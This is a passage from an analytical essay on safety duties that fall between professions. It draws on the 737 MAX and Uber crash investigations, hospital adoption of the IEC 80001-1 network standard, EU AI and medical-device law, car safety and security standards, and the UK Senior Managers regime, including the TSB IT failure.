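The investigations contain a few accidental comparisons. The Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but nobody noticed it because the hardware interlocks prevented any injury. It seems unlikely that AECL managed the software better on the older machine. The outcomes differed because the Therac-25 lacked those interlocks, so the comparison is better evidence for keeping backups than for settling who owns a duty.

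On the flight before the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, the same aircraft had the same faulty sensor reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the electric controls that MCAS was using, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB, that crew's response didn't match Boeing's assumptions either. Investigators might never have examined this flight if the next one had also landed safely.

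The FAA's wider record is another reason for caution. In a covering letter to the agency, the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said its certification process had played a major part in achieving a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Some of the weaknesses the experts found, such as the shortage of human-factors specialists, can't have been unique to the MAX. Either these weaknesses seldom cause a crash by themselves, or they have become more dangerous as aircraft software has grown more complicated. The experts favoured the second explanation.

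Accident investigations can also miss harm that doesn't cause an obvious accident. No single death would have drawn attention to Epic's sepsis score, so it took researchers with access to hospital records to discover how many cases the software missed.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't been told. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages of records and could search them for concerns about sensors and reaction times. But in 2015 the engineer's question about a faulty sensor was one of a great many about a new aircraft, and most of the others presumably turned out not to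 matter.

Hindsight weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Boeing's employees wrote about their worry over training costs five years before the first crash, and Uber's managers had already dismissed operators for using their phones. Those records show what people knew and wanted at the time. It is much less certain that a reasonable engineer who read the December 2015 email would have stopped the project.

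Investigators' own professions also limit what they can assess. The experts who reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX were supposed to consider whether its design suited maintenance crews, but they reached no conclusion because none of them was a maintenance expert.

### Cost and schedule as a rival explanation

A sceptic could explain the Boeing and Uber accidents without mentioning professional boundaries. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive training, and Uber wanted more cars on the road. If managers had given safety more weight, their staff might have found a way to work together.

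The technical evidence partly supports the sceptic, because neither Boeing nor Uber had to wait for a new discovery or a new kind of specialist. Boeing had already built a two-sensor version of MCAS for a military tanker, and after the crashes it began changing the MAX to use two sensors as well. Uber restored Volvo's braking within nine months.

At Boeing, the wish to save money probably helped create the gap in regulators' knowledge. The FAA's staff couldn't examine a program closely if Boeing presented it as a small change to an old one, and the officials who decided what pilots should learn couldn't ask for training on a feature missing from the draft manual. Training courses for FAA staff wouldn't have solved this unless Boeing also had to tell them more. A team may lack knowledge because another team gains from keeping it uninformed, so an investigator who finds such a gap should ask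 who controlled the information.

Cost pressure has the same weakness as gaps between professions when used to explain accidents. Almost every commercial project is short of time and money, including those that never hurt anyone. The evidence at Boeing is stronger because employees linked a particular decision about MCAS to a particular cost. For Uber, the NTSB records only that removing the second operator allowed the company to run more cars, which doesn't prove that anyone knowingly accepted more danger in return.

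### Harm despite a clear owner

Some duties that had owners went no better, which suggests that unowned duties were not the main cause of these failures. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer, the executive in charge of its engineering, approved MCAS. He told the committee's staff that his job was to ensure the aircraft met all its requirements. But he didn't know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, and he learned about the pilot's ten-second reaction only while preparing for his interview in 2020.

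He had plenty of authority but lacked information that his own engineers had. Someone responsible for an entire aircraft can't examine every program on it, so it may be fairer to say that nobody was responsible for the question of how pilots would react to MCAS, even though he was responsible for the MAX as a whole. If so, assigning a duty to a named person is useful only when the duty is narrow enough for one person to follow.

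Uber's self-driving division had someone responsible for safety. It had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and it gave the duties of safety manager to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. That person was therefore responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were too risky. TSB, a British bank whose move to a new computer system failed in 2018, also had an executive responsible for its technology.

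The Uber case is the strongest evidence that giving a duty a clear owner is not enough. Uber had given the operator sole charge of monitoring the automated system. She had at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and knew the rule about phones. Yet she looked away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB points to decades of research showing that people are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable.

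When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in each car and made the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. It also installed a camera that detects when the driver has looked away for several seconds. The system alerts the other operator immediately and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the recording.

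## What happened when professions were given a joint standard

Uber could reorganise its safety work because it employed everyone involved. A hospital that connects a ventilator to its computer network can't do this as easily, because the people who understand the ventilator, the network and the patient work for different departments and companies. In 2010 two international standards bodies, IEC and ISO, tried to settle who should do what by publishing a joint standard called IEC 80001-1.

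### Devices that failed once connected

Hospitals used to run bedside monitors on separate networks that the manufacturer supplied and clinical engineers maintained. To save money and get readings into electronic records, many hospitals then moved them onto the general network that also carries email. The manufacturer had tested the monitors and the IT department ran the network, but nobody had necessarily tested the two together.

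*Risikomanagement für medizinische Netzwerke in der Intensiv- und Notfallmedizin*, a German position paper (Ahlbrandt, Röhrig and colleagues, 2013), describes several real failures. One ventilator switched itself off without sounding an alarm after staff connected it to a records system. The system repeatedly requested data, and each request used a little more of the ventilator's memory until its software crashed. In another intensive care unit, a program that relayed alarms from infusion pumps lost several of them, and nurses who relied on it responded late. In a third case, a computer worm spread to patient-monitoring stations during maintenance work on an X-ray archive.

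Hospitals usually can't install virus scanners or security updates on medical devices unless the manufacturer allows it. Medical-device staff are wary of changing a machine that has passed its tests, while IT staff want to install security updates as quickly as possible. Each habit makes sense within its own profession. IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010) lists this conflict among the problems it was meant to address. It also notes that regulators already covered how manufacturers design devices and how clinicians use them, but paid less attention to how hospitals connect them to networks.

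In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called a meeting about networked devices, and an international working group spent the next five years on the standard. The group's members came from one committee on medical electrical equipment and another on health informatics, so both professions helped to write it. Of the 18 ISO members that voted, 17 approved the standard.

### What the standard asks of each party

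IEC 80001-1 gives the hospital overall responsibility for any network with a medical device on it, and divides the work as follows.

| Party | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Hospital's top management | Decide how much risk is acceptable, provide staff and money, appoint a risk manager |
| Medical IT-network risk manager | Collect information from clinical, device and IT staff, keep the risk records, report to top management |
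| Device manufacturer | Explain how to connect the device safely and what it needs from the network |
| Other IT suppliers | Provide technical information, including known incompatibilities |

According to Ahlbrandt and colleagues, the risk manager also decides whether the hospital may connect a device, and on what conditions. Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff in technology companies, who rarely had that kind of power.

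The parties record their duties in a responsibility agreement, which BSI describes as a way to establish who does what among the hospital, the manufacturers and the IT suppliers throughout the life of the network. For the ventilator that crashed, an agreement might have required the supplier of the records system to test its software on that model for a week, the manufacturer to state how many data requests the ventilator could handle, and a clinical engineer to approve the connection. It might also have set out who had to tell whom before either company changed its software.

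On paper, the standard deals with three of the four explanations for unowned duties. It requires specialists to share what they know, which should help with missing knowledge. It names who does each task, which should prevent diffusion of responsibility. It also requires top management to provide resources, which should help people who lack authority. But it gives a reluctant hospital no reason to adopt it, because its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to comply, and IEC doesn't certify compliance.

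### What Irish hospitals knew about it

The most detailed evidence on adoption comes from a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, *Risk Management Process for Physiological Monitors on a Medical IT Network* (Fitzgerald, 2017). Fitzgerald sent a survey to 90 IT and clinical engineering managers in Irish hospitals, and 27% replied. Of these, 96% said their hospital had medical devices connected to a network, but only 18% knew that the standard defines a medical IT network as one with at least one medical device on it. Nearly a third were unaware of the standard, and none had assessed whether their hospital complied with it.

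With so few replies, 18% is only about four people. The true figure for all 90 managers may well be lower, because managers who had never heard of the standard had less reason to answer questions about it. But someone can manage a network safely without knowing the official definition. One respondent's hospital kept its medical and business traffic on separate virtual networks, which is a common precaution. The respondent had never read the standard and didn't know whether this was acceptable.

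Fitzgerald also asked what was holding the standard back. The top three answers were knowledge of the standard, clarity over roles and responsibilities, and governance of the network. One respondent thought the main barrier was whether responsibility rested with IT or with clinical engineering. Another described a "Them and US" relationship between the two departments. They constantly debated where one's responsibility ended and the other's began, down to the individual cable, which is the kind of argument the standard was supposed to settle.

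The standard was hard to read, which was part of the problem. Fitzgerald asked seven IT and clinical engineering managers from Dublin's three children's hospitals to assess their own networks with the official guidance, which is a long series of questions. Most found this extremely difficult. He then put the same questions, without changing the wording, into a spreadsheet that showed each one beside its explanation, and most found that extremely easy.

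The managers had already worked through the questions once, and some of them were Fitzgerald's colleagues, so the spreadsheet probably helped less than these answers suggest. The trial still supports the knowledge explanation, because a better layout seems to have removed a real obstacle. It doesn't show that any of the hospitals later adopted the standard.

### Adoption in other countries

People who have tried the standard have generally found it useful. Fitzgerald describes a Canadian long-term care facility that applied it to a new alarm system after a patient safety incident. The staff found several risks, some of which involved staffing and ease of use rather than the devices, and reported substantial savings. In Germany, a team tested a chain of connected intensive-care devices, found 11 risks that could have affected patients, and dealt with all of them. A large teaching hospital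 in Dublin learned a good deal about its responsibilities but had trouble with the language. These were single projects by people who had chosen to use the standard, so they show that it can work but not how often hospitals use it.

Richter and Ammenwerth interviewed 22 experts for *IT risk management for medical devices in hospital IT networks* and turned their advice into a catalogue of 49 practical measures. They tested the catalogue at an Austrian hospital with 325 beds and 17 medical devices on its network, where nobody had been managing risk according to the standard. The hospital's head of IT, its head of medical technology and an IT project manager put 38 of the measures into practice within three months. They rated most of these as easy and only a few as very complex.

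This result suggests that an ordinary hospital could do the work. The heads of both departments were already there, and they managed most of it in a few months once somebody had asked them to and given them clear instructions. Richter and Ammenwerth can't say whether the request or the instructions mattered more, because no comparison hospital received the catalogue without the researchers. They also didn't show that patients became safer, and they describe the standard's effect on cybersecurity as unknown.

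German hospitals reacted to the standard with some alarm. Ahlbrandt and colleagues report that it left many of them uncertain about their responsibilities and legal liability. In its *Aktions-Steckbrief* (2016), a fact sheet, the association of German hospital IT managers (KH-IT) told members that they had no duty to adopt the standard, but that proof of suitable risk management could help them fend off a charge of gross negligence after an accident. This gave hospitals a modest incentive, but only if their managers expected an accident and a lawsuit.

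Some hospitals have tried to solve the problem by merging their IT and medical technology departments. For *Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2020) interviewed representatives of 16 German hospitals, most of them university hospitals. Eleven kept the two departments separate, three had put one of them in a subsidiary, and two had a joint department. Attackers had compromised data or systems at three of the 16 hospitals, and none of those three had a joint department.

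This is very weak evidence that bringing the two kinds of expertise together helps, though Willing and colleagues take it as a point in favour. If the three successful attacks had struck hospitals at random, there would still have been a 65% chance that both hospitals with joint departments escaped. The interviews do show that ten years after the standard came out, most of these hospitals still had the division that made it necessary.

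### The 2021 edition

*Revising IEC 80001-1* (MacMahon, Cooper and McCaffery, 2018) collected complaints about the standard's first edition while it was under revision, including that nothing motivated top management to implement it and that hospitals' IT and biomedical engineering departments weren't aligned.

The second edition of IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021) covers health software as well as devices, so it suits a hospital's risk score better than the first. It also has separate clauses on assigning authority and accountability and on allocating resources. These clauses address the right problems, but hospital managers who haven't adopted the standard have no reason to follow them.

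Experts disagree about whether the new edition is easier to use. Richter and Ammenwerth think it gives more concrete recommendations but remains complex. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, found the older editions much more helpful. It complains that many requirements are too vague to check, such as one that a process must "ensure a communication mechanism". It also complains that readers of one chapter have to follow references back through several others. The consultancy sells help with risk management, so it benefits if hospitals find the standard difficult, but anyone with a copy can check these complaints.

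The new text also took time to reach people. VDE's German version, *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2023), came out more than a year after the original. None of these works reports how many hospitals use the second edition. MacMahon and Richardson (2023) still write in *Pathways, technology and the patient* that hospitals have struggled to implement the standard's requirements.

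### Whose job was it to adopt the standard?

The standard created the role of risk manager to bring the professions together, but a hospital had no such person until its top management decided to adopt the standard. Before then, somebody else had to read it, explain it to the directors and ask for money. The head of IT or the head of clinical engineering could do this, but it was in neither one's job description, so the standard had created another duty that no one owned.

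The heads of both departments also needed each other, so neither had much reason to start alone, as in the version of the volunteer's dilemma where a task needs two groups. In an interview soon after publication, one of the standard's authors predicted that cooperation between the two departments would be among the biggest challenges. To adopt the standard, hospitals already needed some of the cooperation it was supposed to produce.

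People who promoted the standard seem to have understood that they had to reach the directors. AAMI's *Health IT Risk Management*, a guide from an American association for medical technology, is written for senior executives and opens with an acknowledgment of how busy they are. But telling executives about the risk can't make them put it ahead of all their other work.

There are other possible explanations for the slow adoption. A hospital may have decided that separate networks and an ordinary IT security programme were enough. Ahlbrandt and colleagues recommend the standard but admit that it requires more documentation and staff, and they advise hospitals to begin with a small part of the network. A small hospital with few connected devices might reasonably have spent the money on something else. But deliberate refusal seems to have been uncommon in Ireland, since the survey there found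 that people barely knew the standard.

### Making the manufacturers act

The United States instead passed a law that applies to manufacturers. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required anyone seeking approval for a new internet-capable medical device to send the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. The applicant must also have a process for issuing updates and list the device's software components. From October 2023 the FDA was ready to turn away applications that lacked this material.

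A manufacturer needs approval to sell the device, so it can't overlook this duty as a hospital can overlook a voluntary standard. A single department also prepares the application and will notice if the plan is missing. The law therefore largely settles who has to start.

It is much harder to tell whether the law has made patients safer. A company can write a good plan and carry it out badly. The law also doesn't cover devices that were already on the market unless the manufacturer changes them enough to need a new review. Hospitals keep equipment for a long time, and Willing and colleagues note that they may keep using devices well after the manufacturer stops issuing security updates. Even if the law works perfectly, most of a hospital's devices could remain unaffected for years. A fall in attacks might also have other causes, such as better network security.

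The law does not assign the work inside the hospital to anyone. When a manufacturer issues an update, somebody has to find every affected machine, choose a time when no patient is using it, and test that it still works. DOTmed, a trade news site, quotes an executive at a device security company who says that in most hospitals "no single team owns" the security of connected devices from end to end. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but DOTmed describes clinical engineers managing the devices, IT running the network, and security staff joining late or not at all, which is the arrangement the 2010 standard was meant to replace.

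Digital Health Insights similarly reports that clinical engineers and outside vendors may install devices without telling the security staff, who can't update machines they don't know about. The problem can persist even where responsibility for security looks clear. In a German hospital survey by BDO/DKI (2025), 95% of respondents said the IT department was responsible for IT security day to day, but it's unclear from that answer whether a networked infusion pump counts as IT.

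### AI medical devices under two European laws

AI adds another group of specialists and several more rules to this arrangement. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) found that different agencies in the United States oversee the approval of AI devices, health record software, hospital payments, privacy and advertising claims. No agency has authority over an AI system from design to retirement. Like the regulators in 2010, these agencies pay more attention to a product before sale than to what happens to it in a hospital.

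The European Union has a single AI law, the AI Act, but it overlaps with medical device law. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device, and in most cases an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act classifies an AI product as high-risk if device law requires that assessment, and the manufacturer must then satisfy both laws. Device law requires the product to be safe and perform as intended, while the AI Act adds requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

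In June 2025 two official groups, one for medical devices and one for AI, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, explaining that medical device law and AI law apply at the same time and complement each other. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents and one quality management system for both, and the same independent body can check the AI requirements during the device assessment. This should spare companies some duplicated work. The guidance also gives device specialists and AI specialists a shared description of the task.

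The guidance helps less with rechecking a model after installation. The AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and the hospital to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks. Because each has part of the duty, each may leave calculating the model's accuracy to the other. A responsibility agreement would suit this situation well, because it could state that the hospital sends the vendor patient outcomes every three months, that the vendor calculates the accuracy within 30 days, and that a named hospital manager decides whether to switch the model off.

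In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to the rules under device law. Manufacturers would then deal with one main law, and two groups of officials would be less likely to leave a question to each other. But device regulators would need to learn about subjects like bias in training data, and patients could lose some protection until the Commission had written the new requirements.

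The proposal is part of a wider revision of device law and will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules is a separate measure and is already law.

### Standards that arrived after the law

Those rules depend on standards. The AI Act requires a company to make its system suitably accurate and robust, but doesn't specify how to measure this. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and officially recognised. MacMahon and Richardson explain that these standards attract manufacturers because following one creates a legal presumption that the product meets the corresponding requirements of the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must prove compliance another way.

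The Johner Institute points out that IEC 80001-1 isn't harmonised, so a hospital that follows it gets no such presumption.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deadline was the end of April 2025. Their joint committee missed it, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their usual procedures to speed up the work.

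The timetable was always ambitious. The Commission made its request more than a year before the law was final, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change. It also couldn't copy the existing international AI standards, because they deal largely with risks to the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An engineer can estimate how often a component will fail, but has no established method for estimating how often a hiring tool will violate somebody's right to equal treatment. Engineers, lawyers and civil society groups had to agree on one by consensus, in a process that relies heavily on people whose employers let them take part.

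This is a large-scale version of Carlile's problem of boundaries between specialists. The disagreement comes partly from vocabulary, because "risk" means different things to an insurer, an engineer and a human rights lawyer, and partly from interests, because a precise requirement will cost some companies more than others.

The committee's delay contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what compliance involved. That was a reasonable argument, but it lets a slow joint standard delay a compulsory duty as well as a voluntary one. Companies that prefer a later start also have little reason to hurry the committee.

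### Safety and security in cars

Carmakers have had to solve a similar problem. Functional safety engineers make sure that a fault in a car's electronics doesn't injure anyone, and cybersecurity engineers protect the same electronics from attackers. Their aims can conflict. A safety engineer wants a braking command to reach the wheels immediately, but a security engineer wants the brakes to check first that the command is genuine, which takes time. After a crash, the safety engineer wants the doors to unlock automatically, but the security engineer worries that a thief could imitate the crash signal.

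In the car industry, functional safety and cybersecurity engineers have separate standards that were designed to fit together. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, requires companies to maintain communication between the two teams. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard published in 2021, uses the severity scale from ISO 26262 to rate how badly an attack could injure people, so both teams can compare the harm from a hacked brake with the harm from a broken one. Each standard also has its own version of the responsibility agreement, in which a carmaker and its supplier divide the work on a component.

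This may be a better model than a single standard for both professions. Engineers can keep the methods they know, and need a common language only where their work meets. The approach has also attracted interest in medicine. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*, a 2023 paper, uses the car industry's threat analysis method on connected equipment in operating theatres. According to the paper, a tool that device manufacturers commonly use to find possible failures wasn't designed for security risks.

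But carmakers, unlike hospitals, had a regulatory reason to adopt the cybersecurity standard. Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity risks, including those from its suppliers, before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The European Union has applied this requirement to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation doesn't make ISO/SAE 21434 compulsory, but the standard is an obvious way to prepare for the assessment.

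A carmaker also has more bargaining power than a hospital. It decides how the whole vehicle fits together and can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't sign an agreement. A hospital may have thousands of devices from many manufacturers, and one hospital's refusal will seldom persuade a large company to change its product. If the number of attacks eventually shows that the standards for cars succeeded, it will be hard to separate their effect from the effects of the regulation and the carmakers' bargaining power.

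### Which problems a joint standard can solve

If the theory of unowned duties is right, a joint standard will help specialists who don't understand each other, but won't supply a budget or a motive. The history of IEC 80001-1 broadly supports this. The teams in Canada, Germany and Austria that used the standard found risks or put new safeguards in place. The complaints MacMahon and colleagues collected were about uninterested managers and departments that didn't work together.

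The prediction overstates how much a standard improves knowledge, though. A standard helps only the people who read it, and in Ireland the standard's obscurity was one of the top barriers to using it. IEC sells both the text and the technical reports that explain it, and many of the people who were supposed to apply the standard didn't know its vocabulary. A hospital may therefore need someone to explain a standard that was meant to help professions understand each other. Richter and Ammenwerth published their catalogue free and in German partly for this reason.

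The prediction about authority is perhaps too harsh. A risk manager who can refuse to connect a device and who reports directly to the hospital's directors has more power than most of the people in the interview studies. A written standard can also help a clinical engineer who wants to delay an unsafe connection, because the engineer can cite an international document instead of a personal opinion. But the standard can't grant these powers, so someone who already controls the budget has to.

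The hospital standard (IEC 80001-1) and the car cybersecurity standard differ most in the incentives to follow them. Both are voluntary, and both cover how professions share information and record who does what. Following the car standard helps a company get its product approved, while following the hospital standard offers only some protection in a lawsuit that may never happen. The incentive comes from the law around the standard, so regulators can add one without rewriting the standard itself. An insurer or a large customer could also add one by requiring compliance in its contracts.

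Ontario's experience with surgical checklists suggests that making a standard compulsory also has limits. If a regulator required every hospital to have a responsibility agreement for its AI models, most would probably produce one, but a hospital could copy a template, have the vendor sign it and then ignore it. To find out whether the agreement had changed anything, an inspector would have to ask for the last accuracy check and the name of the person who had acted on it.

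## What happened when one person was made answerable

Since March 2016, British banks have had to tell their regulators which individuals are answerable for which duties. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covered insurers in full by the end of 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Two regulators enforce it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which deals with how firms treat customers and markets.

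### How the British rules find an owner for each duty

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime assigns responsibilities to individual managers. The regulators start with a list. Some responsibilities belong to a particular post, so the head of finance answers for the firm's money and the head of operations for its internal technology. Others, called Prescribed Responsibilities, don't belong to any post, and the firm has to give each one to a senior manager. They include the firm's culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its outsourcing. A further category, "other overall responsibility", is for managers who run something not on the list.

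Each manager then has a Statement of Responsibilities, which describes what he or she answers for. The firm also draws up a Management Responsibilities Map, which puts everyone's responsibilities in one document so that gaps are easier to see. Suppose one manager answers for the bank's own computer systems and another for its contracts with suppliers. Each statement looks complete on its own, but a reader comparing the two may find that nobody answers for testing a supplier's software once it is running.

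The last part is personal liability. According to Mondaq's *The UK Senior Managers Regime*, senior managers have had a legal "duty of responsibility" since May 2016, which exposes them to enforcement action if a breach happens in an area they are responsible for. The regulator must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers can delegate work, but they must also take reasonable steps when they do so.

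In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the list and the map identify one player, and the liability adds a loss for that player if the task goes undone. The rules don't provide a budget, but a manager who asks for an analyst and is refused in writing has some evidence of having taken reasonable steps. This gives the manager a reason to ask and the firm a reason to think before refusing.

Some bankers tried to avoid being held accountable when the UK's accountability rules took effect. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* describes firms that hoped to "juniorise" posts, and managers who said they merely reported to someone more senior. The regulators pushed back, and such attempts weren't widespread, according to one person familiar with the process.

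The regime already covers some AI. Since May 2024, the PRA has expected any bank that calculates its capital requirements with its own models to name a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of all its models, including those that use machine learning. A hospital has no equivalent obligation to name someone responsible for its risk score.

### What banks said had changed

For its evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 firms and some of their senior managers. Among those who replied, 96% of firms and 94% of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the sample was less than 10% of regulated firms. A small sample isn't a serious problem if the PRA chose the firms well. A more worrying problem is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked, and the PRA itself advises caution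 for this reason.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were judging their bosses, not themselves. But the group surveyed also widened over those years, so some of the increase may have come from different people answering.

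The PRA's records are weaker evidence for the regime than its survey. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts in total. Either senior managers behaved very well or firms were reluctant to report them. Firms also cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but older pay rules already encouraged this, and the PRA couldn't show that the regime had added to it.

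Researchers outside the regulators also found mixed effects. In *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) report on interviews with senior people in the industry. Several thought decisions had become more conscientious, and some had noticed clearer records of how managers reached them. Others described "defensive" managers who called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. Most interviewees thought the liability had done little to put people off senior jobs, contrary to what Hickman and Brener had expected.

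A manager who documents everything may be checking more carefully or only preparing a defence, and outsiders can't easily tell which. At the imagined hospital, a defensive owner might commission an accuracy check every quarter and file the results, which would be an improvement. The same owner might also switch off a useful score because no one is blamed for a score that isn't running.

Australia introduced similar rules for banks in 2018. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023) drew on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations, and found that executives felt more accountable and took more care over risk. This happened even though, according to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, the regulator had not yet brought a case and the rules relied mainly on boards to hold executives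 to account.

Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers and concluded that banks had become more cautious. None of this work compares banks' losses or system failures with what would have happened without the regime. That comparison would be difficult because regulators also made banks hold more capital and changed their pay rules in the same period.

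### Very few fines

Punishment under the regime has been rare, so if fear of it explains the change, that fear doesn't come from how often people are punished. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. That was still the only fine after seven years, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter. The case concerned his own conduct, not a task that several people had left to each other.

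A second fine followed in April 2023. If the number of posts had stayed at about 7,850, two fines in seven years would mean roughly one a year for every 27,000 posts. A manager who weighed up those odds would not spend much to avoid a fine. But investigations are more frequent than fines, and one can hurt a career even if it ends without a penalty. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

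Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of cases was a failure. Some thought the regime should prevent trouble, so counting punishments was the wrong way to judge it. Hickman and Brener's full article on the same research, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that low enforcement matters little except as a signal. But bankers who took the threat seriously in 2016, when nobody knew how the regulators would behave, may take it less seriously after a decade of seeing how rarely regulators act.

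### TSB's supplier and its letter

The second fine is the closest the regime has come to being tested on a cross-cutting duty. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, used computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB and planned to move it to a new platform that Sabadell's IT companies, known as SABIS, would build and run. In the main move, over a weekend in April 2018, the data transferred safely, but online, telephone and branch services then failed, and some problems lasted for months. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

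Before the move, somebody had to establish that SABIS was ready. TSB's staff knew what the bank needed, SABIS knew the platform, and SABIS's suppliers knew the parts they had provided. Formally, the duty had an unusually clear owner. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) says that Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the move and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the move would make its systems unstable. He had influence too, since he was instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017.

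About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. SABIS noted that some tests weren't finished, and it relied on assurances it had received or expected from its suppliers. The PRA found that these assurances were partly statements of good intention, and that several came with caveats. In a memo recommending the move, Abarca confirmed that TSB could rely on the letter. He hadn't checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances, and the board's papers didn't include the letter. He also hadn't made TSB formally reassess SABIS, although each of the smaller launches in the months before had run into trouble.

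The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. It decided he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly.

Abarca was clearly responsible and had considerable authority, but he still accepted another organisation's word, much as the firms at Grenfell Tower did. Lack of knowledge probably wasn't the reason, because he had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015. That history may have made him more willing to trust SABIS, though the PRA doesn't suggest so. The schedule was also tight, and TSB had fallen behind its testing plan.

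Naming an owner made it much easier to say afterwards who should have done what. The PRA could tell from Abarca's own statement of responsibilities, so it avoided the problem of many hands. It is harder to judge whether this deters other managers. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the bank's fines. A single case also can't show how many other managers have refused to accept a supplier's letter because they knew they would be held responsible.

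### Britain reduces the paperwork

The UK government now thinks that parts of the regime burden firms more than their benefits justify. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), its response to a 2025 consultation, aims to halve the regime's overall burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. Firms would be able to appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people will be appointed.

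The largest cuts affect staff below the senior managers. Firms must currently certify every year that employees who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, and the FCA estimated that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

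The reforms would also repeal the detailed legal provisions on Statements of Responsibilities, although the regulators could put similar requirements in their own rules. Firms had complained about rewriting these statements whenever someone took over a duty temporarily. The complaint is fair, but duties are also easily lost during a temporary absence. Some respondents warned that responsibilities might become diluted, and others that too few senior management posts would leave gaps, especially in complicated international firms.

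In April 2026, the FCA brought in most of the changes that didn't need a new law. Those that do need one depend on a Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was still before Parliament in November, when Salem and Borley (2026) wrote *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*. If the bill passes, the reforms could help to show which part of the regime matters. If standards hold up with far less paperwork, naming a few senior people probably accounted for most of the regime's effect.

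### Laboratory directors

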